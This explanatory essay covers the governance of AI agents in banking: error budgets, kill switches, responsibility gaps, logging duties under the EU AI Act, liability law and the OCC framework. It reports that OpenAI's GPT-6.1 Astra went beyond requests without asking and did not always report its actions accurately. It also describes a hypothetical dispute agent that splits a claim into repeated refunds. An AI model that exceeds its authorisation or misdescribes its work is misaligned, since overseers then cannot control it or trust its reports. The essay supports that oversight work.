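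Reviewers can miss violations too. The bank can test them by adding cases that it knows contain violations. If they find 12 of 20 planted violations, their detection rate is about 60%. If they also find three real violations in the monthly sample, the bank can estimate that the sample contained five and that the agent committed about 167 that month. That estimate would put the agent over its budget, while the uncorrected count would have put it just within.

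### Whether banks can stop their AI systems

Many banks may be unable to stop an AI system quickly, but the best-known figure does not establish this. It comes from the headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. A kill switch takes a system out of use immediately.

The article reported on Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April survey of 230 people at American banks, from small community banks to very large ones. About six in ten were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products and services to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

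The bankers surveyed were asked in which of four areas of AI incident response their bank was least prepared. Of the respondents, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The rest chose putting things right for customers or preparing for attacks.

The question asked respondents to choose their bank's weakest area of incident response, so the answers don't show how many banks had a kill switch. A respondent from a well-prepared bank still had to choose something, and one whose bank had no kill switch might have thought its regulatory reporting was even worse. Random answers would have given any two options about 50% between them. The survey also counted people, not banks. It supports only the conclusion that about a third of these respondents considered stopping a model their bank's weakest area. That share has a margin of error of about six percentage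 points, assuming a random sample.

#### What a working right to stop requires

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a kill switch needs a named person authorised to use it, clear conditions for its use, and someone responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. They warn that a committee that shares this responsibility tends to stall when speed matters most. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, but their advice does not depend on the survey.

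They also want the bank to have a tested plan for carrying on without the system. A kill switch is useless if managers won't use it because essential work would stop. The dispute agent does work that would otherwise take about 200 clerks. If the bank no longer employs those clerks, the compliance officer will hesitate to stop the agent, even if the bank's rules clearly give her the power to do so.

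Deciding to stop an agent is easier when the stop can be partial. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that banks should be able to slow a system down, restrict it or put a person in the loop before they stop it completely. If hotel claims are 1% of the agent's cases, the officer could withdraw only those and have two clerks handle them.

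Meghji thinks knowing when to use the switch is harder than having one. The bank could write down some triggers in advance, such as a second refund on one dispute or an exceeded error budget. It should also practise using the switch. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch is not a control unless someone has tested it in production.

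Some stops should be automatic. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when their approvers cannot be reached. If a refund needs approval at night, the bank could hold it until morning, which would be much cheaper than having a compliance officer on duty around the clock.

The bank may not control the switch if it rents the agent. Duffus and May point out that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless the supplier's contract grants it, and that older software contracts typically do not. They recommend contracts that require the supplier to report incidents promptly and tell the bank when it changes the model. The bank can still partly protect itself by controlling what the agent connects to. If the payment software belongs to the bank, the officer can block refunds there without the supplier's help.

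### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used a right to stop in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because, although less lazy than its predecessor, it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (*OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, The Business Times). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions. The Wall Street Journal reported that it did not always disclose its actions accurately.

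A dispute agent that exceeds its instructions can act outside the limits it was assessed for, even on an ordinary case. If it also misdescribes its work, this is harder to detect, and a product team that relies on its summaries might never learn of it.

The internal Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that reviewed OpenAI's remedies after the Hugging Face attack also have a say in such decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders may reject the group's recommendations, subject to the committee's oversight. The committee can also halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that it can ask for a delay until the company has taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever had to intervene. That confidentiality makes the committee's independence hard to judge, because outsiders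 cannot distinguish a committee that never needs to object from one that fails to object when it should.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. The advisory group and the board committee "may" examine the resulting decisions. The document does not make clear who held back GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether that person could have done so against the chief executive's wishes.

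Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duties seriously but argues that governments, not private companies, should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors may take advantage of any pause.

His argument extends the case against letting the product team decide when to stop an agent to the whole company. An internal safety group may be independent of the engineers, but it still works for a business that loses money when a release is late. The GPT-6.1 decision is some evidence that such a group can prevail, since OpenAI gave up a launch just before its own conference. But one decision does not show that another company under the same pressure would do the same.

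Stopping a model is also easier before release than afterwards. No customer yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company had test results to compare with a standard. This example supports having written standards and a real power to refuse release, but it is weak evidence that a company would withdraw an agent already handling 100,000 cases a month.

### Whether anyone is responsible for what nobody foresaw

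Naming an owner may seem unfair, because the product manager could have tested the dispute agent carefully and still not foreseen that it would split a hotel claim. If nobody could have predicted this, it is not obvious that anybody deserves blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know what the machine will do and control it. Matthias argued that this does not hold for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot in principle predict what they will do later. Blaming these people would be unjust, and the machine cannot take the blame either. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

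The dispute agent raises the same difficulty even if it does not learn after release, because its path is unpredictable anyway. But Matthias infers a lack of control too quickly from an unpredictable action. People can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing what form the harm will take. The bank could not foresee the three refunds, but it knew the agent might do something unforeseen and chose to let it pay out money with no limit per dispute.

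#### Replies to Matthias

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible involves several practices, including blaming, asking for reasons and demanding amends, and that these are flexible enough to cope with new technology. On this view, a customer the agent treated badly can still demand an explanation and a correction from the bank, even if no employee was at fault.

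Peter Königs is more cautious. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he asks those who believe in such gaps to explain more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. He is not convinced that gaps have harmful consequences or that they violate the ethics of war. A bank can assign someone the job of preventing the next mistake, whether or not anyone was to blame for the last one, so a gap need not cause harm by leaving nobody with a reason to prevent mistakes.

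In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from two gaps in accountability, where people cannot explain their part in an outcome to those affected or to the public. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, where the people who design and use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. They trace the gaps to organisations and laws as well as to technology.

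This division is the most useful reply for the bank. The hotel claim clearly involves a gap in active responsibility, because nobody had the job of looking for combined refunds. It may also involve a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems so that at least one person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. The bank can do this by assigning decision rights, without first settling who deserves blame.

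#### When blame falls on the nearest person

An organisation can also close the gap wrongly, by blaming whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having only limited control, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

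One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable information. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at taking over when it disconnected.

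At the bank, the nearest person might be a clerk who approves one refund a minute, or the compliance officer. Duffus and May are right that a named individual can act faster than a committee, but once someone is named, everybody also knows whom to blame. If the officer has the right to stop the agent but sees only monthly totals, she will answer for frauds she could not have noticed. Before the bank holds her accountable for not stopping the agent, it should give her live data and enough time to read it, and assure her that she will not lose her job for an honest mistake in stopping it.

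## Records, continuing legal duties and liability

A bank and its staff may later have to account for what an agent did, and they will depend on what the bank saved while the agent was working. A compliance officer may have to show what she could see when she stopped the agent or failed to stop it. The product manager may have to show that the agent was within its limits when it paid a claim. The bank may have to explain the payment to a customer, a supervisor or a court.

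### The record of one refund

To account for the second of the three £180 refunds on the hotel claim, the bank has to know what limits applied that day, which version of the agent made the payment, what the agent was permitted to do and what it had already done. It also has to know which checks the refund passed and who was answerable for the agent.

| Part of the record | Entry for the second refund | If nobody saved it at the time |
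|---|---|---|
| Limits in force | First approval: small, clear disputes; £200 per refund; no limit stated per dispute | Recoverable if the bank keeps old approvals |
| Version | Release of the language model, instructions, dispute rules and refund tool | Often lost, because suppliers replace models |
| Permissions | Read accounts, send emails, refund up to £200 | Uncertain, because today's settings may differ |
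| Path so far | Each earlier step, with the text of the invoice and the first £180 refund | Lost |
| Checks applied | £200 ceiling: passed. Total for the dispute, now £360: not checked | Lost |
| Person answerable | Head of disputes; compliance officer with the right to stop the agent | Usually recoverable, perhaps after an argument |

The most useful entry is the note that nothing checked the total refunded. An ordinary payment log lists refunds one at a time, and each looks fine on its own. A record that shows the £360 total next to the £200 limit gives a reader a reason to ask what the limit was for.

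The bank cannot reconstruct the agent's steps by running the case again, because the agent may take different steps the next time. A faithful rerun would also need the original language model, which the supplier may have withdrawn, and every document as it stood when the agent read it.

Asking the agent why it split the claim does not supply the missing information either. The agent would read the case file and write a plausible explanation, and a clerk who had never seen the case could do the same. Anthropic later regretted relying on Claude's statements about what it had believed during the hacking tests.

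Checks like those Kaptein and colleagues propose are easier to reproduce, as long as the bank saved their inputs. But the bank should also log each check that an action passes, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell a check that found nothing wrong from one that never ran.

Storing the records is cheap. If each action takes up ten kilobytes, two million actions a month need 20 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Protecting privacy is harder, because the records contain customers' names, spending and money troubles. The bank has to restrict who can read them and eventually delete them.

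### Logs and comparisons

Even a complete log of an agent's actions is not evidence that anyone compared them with the assessed limits. Systems at JPMorgan and Knight Capital recorded the trouble, but neither firm acted on the records in time.

The bank therefore needs the people who do the comparing to keep a separate record of which cases they read, which limits they used, what they found and what they did about it. If compliance staff read a random 3,000 of the month's 100,000 cases, the hotel claim has a 3% chance of being among them. The record should state that no person read the other 97,000.

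### What the AI Act requires after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs and to assess what the systems do in use. The bank's dispute agent would become high-risk if the bank let it assess the creditworthiness of customers in the EU who wanted an overdraft. If the bank built the agent and used it under its own name, the bank would be both its provider and its *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

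Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must first consider the risks it can foresee from intended use and predictable misuse, and then those that emerge from data on actual use. The bank therefore does not have to anticipate every strange route, but it has to respond when one appears in its data.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. Except for certain biometric systems, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain. A log that left out the text the agent had read might therefore comply, though it would be of little use to an investigator.

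Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limitations, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the bank gave the job to its compliance officer, it would also have to give her the power to intervene. But neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the product team, so the bank could give the job to the product manager instead.

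Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for matters such as testing, handling changes and keeping records, and a statement of who is responsible for each. A bank that follows the EU's financial rules on internal governance automatically meets all of this article except the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

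Article 72, on *post-market monitoring*, comes closest to requiring a comparison with the limits. Throughout the system's life, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance and evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The deployer must monitor the system too, following the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

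#### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread incident or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent could cause a serious incident by refusing people credit because of their ethnicity, but not by overpaying a hotel claim.

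The 15-day deadline runs from awareness of the incident, so it does little about slow detection. The Act would not cover the false police tip, but Anthropic would have met the deadline if it had applied, because most of the delay came before anyone noticed the tip.

Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Engineers who find a fault naturally want to repair it at once, as Knight Capital's did. After a serious incident, they should halt the agent and save its state before making repairs.

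#### When these duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Guides written before July 2026 may give the Act's original date of 2 August 2026.

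EU lawmakers said they extended the AI Act's deadlines because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension.

Strictly, the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 9, 12, 14, 17 and 26, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. But Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so these two articles probably have no practical effect before the others. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template.

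A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the duties only if its provider later makes a significant change to its design. This is a large exception for agents. If a company released a recruitment agent in November 2027 and nobody redesigned it, the agent's behaviour could drift for years without bringing it under the Act. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, but a new pattern of behaviour from the same design apparently would not.

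Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, including an ordinary agent. If the dispute agent emails customers in the EU, the bank has to make clear that they are corresponding with an AI system.

### Liability for a defective product

The AI Act mainly concerns companies and regulators. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) widens the right to compensation for people who have suffered harm. It covers products released from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither directive.

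The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it was careless, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a bank that builds its own agent can be liable even if it never sells it.

Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its computer files, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. The family must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product.

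#### Defects that appear later

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at release. If this defence were always available, the makers of agents could invoke it by blaming a later update or a change in behaviour.

The directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. Most companies that sell agents can, so they remain responsible after the sale.

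A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at release or while the product was within its control. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company foresaw, so it is not enough to show that an agent did something the company did not expect. Researchers have already described how an agent can combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to argue that such a fault was undiscoverable, even if no one had predicted the particular sequence. EU countries may exclude this defence for some kinds of product.

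#### Missing evidence

If the family makes a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut either presumption.

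This gives companies some reason to keep good records, but the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. A company that never saved the agent's path might argue that it had nothing to disclose. The family would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs can end long before the directive's deadline for suing. Under the directive, a person generally must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and within ten years of the product's release. Under the AI Act, a provider must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, but its logs for as little as six months. A court could easily have a full description of the agent's intended behaviour but no record of what it did. A company that expects claims should keep records of the agent's steps in unusual or disputed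 cases for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

None of this would help a customer whose refund the dispute agent wrongly refused. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss, which is the harm a bank's agent is most likely to cause. Customers have to rely on contract, negligence and consumer law for financial loss.

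### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerned a financial loss. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website correctly stated that the reduction was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's application.

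Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

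Moffatt, the customer, had saved a screenshot of the conversation with Air Canada's chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its nature, so Moffatt had better evidence of what the chatbot had done than the airline did.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information, whereas the dispute agent pays out money. The tribunal also did not make companies liable for every chatbot mistake. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which required the tribunal to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A company with evidence of thorough testing and monitoring might have had a stronger defence.

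The decision is still a good guide to how a court might treat the agent's email telling a customer that she should qualify for a larger overdraft. If she relied on the email and lost money, the bank could hardly blame the agent. The bank could argue that it had taken reasonable care, but to prove this it would need records of more than a careful approval a year earlier.

### British banks and their senior managers

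A British bank with only British customers is largely outside these EU laws. Its main guide is the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, whose definition of a model includes systems with qualitative output. The dispute agent's language model could therefore fall under them, whereas the American guidance covers only quantitative estimates.

Under the principles, a bank should keep an inventory of its models, including each model's purpose, limitations and validation findings. If tests reveal a serious weakness, the bank should consider restricting the model's use. These expectations give the compliance officer some support, but they were written for models that produce outputs for people to use, and an inventory entry would not record which steps an agent took on a claim.

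The bank should also make a senior manager responsible for its overall handling of model risk. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Britain introduced for banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

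The Prudential Regulation Authority used this power in 2023, when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers could not get into their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly, including by checking that the supplier was ready to run the system.

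The test of reasonable steps works fairly well for unpredictable systems and avoids much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. A manager need not have foreseen that an agent would split a hotel claim. It may be enough to ask whether the manager had arranged for people to look for payments outside the agent's purpose and act on them. But a senior manager at a large bank may be responsible for hundreds of models and never have heard of this agent. The regime makes a named person responsible at the top, but the bank still has to name one for each agent.

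### What American regulators have issued

American regulators left agents out of SR 26-2 in April 2026. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, announced that it, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. They had apparently not issued it by early December.

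The FDIC did publish its own request about how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions agents among the emerging technologies and asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments. That question is narrower than how a bank should govern an agent.

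All three agencies have meanwhile asked banks what limits they place on agents and how they approve and monitor agents' actions, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), an October Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. They also asked whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions and shut the agents down. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

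On 4 November, the OCC went further and published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC tells examiners to judge an agent by the possible consequences of its failure rather than its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

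Much of the OCC's framework concerns the evidence a bank could provide. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, which data it may use, which actions it may take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may do this before release and again after a material change. Its inventory may link these boundaries to an owner. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

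National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that the framework's considerations include keeping records that would let a bank reconstruct an agent's significant actions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when updates and new instructions change its behaviour. The OCC, a bank supervisor, has thus accepted much of the argument that approval before release is not enough.

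The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The framework matters mainly because examiners may use it to choose their questions, and a bank with no record of what its agent did would find those questions hard to answer.

### Whether records give control

Critics of these duties can point to Knight Capital and JPMorgan, which had little control despite plenty of documentation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the recent changes more cosmetic than real. EU lawmakers conceded in the Omnibus that compliance had been more burdensome than expected.

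Paperwork can also use up the time that staff need for supervision. If the bank's clerks spent five minutes writing up each of the agent's 100,000 monthly cases, this would take more than 8,300 hours a month and occupy about 55 full-time employees who could otherwise be reading the cases. Software should record what the agent does, and people should write only what software cannot, such as why they judged a payment to be outside the agent's purpose.

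But records improve control when a person or a monitor uses them before the agent acts. The experiments by Hossain and colleagues were small, but the monitor and the volunteers both stopped more violations when they had a record of the agent's earlier steps.

A bank can make its refund process depend on its records. The payment software could refuse any refund that arrives without the agent's version and the total already paid on the dispute. The agent's approval could also expire each month unless the compliance officer signs a comparison of its behaviour with its limits. Without her signature, the agent could only propose refunds to clerks.

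The officer might sign without reading, especially if the product team was waiting. The bank could test for this by planting violations in the sample, as it can when measuring an error budget. If she signed off a month containing 20 planted violations and reported none of them, the bank would know that her sign-off was only paperwork.
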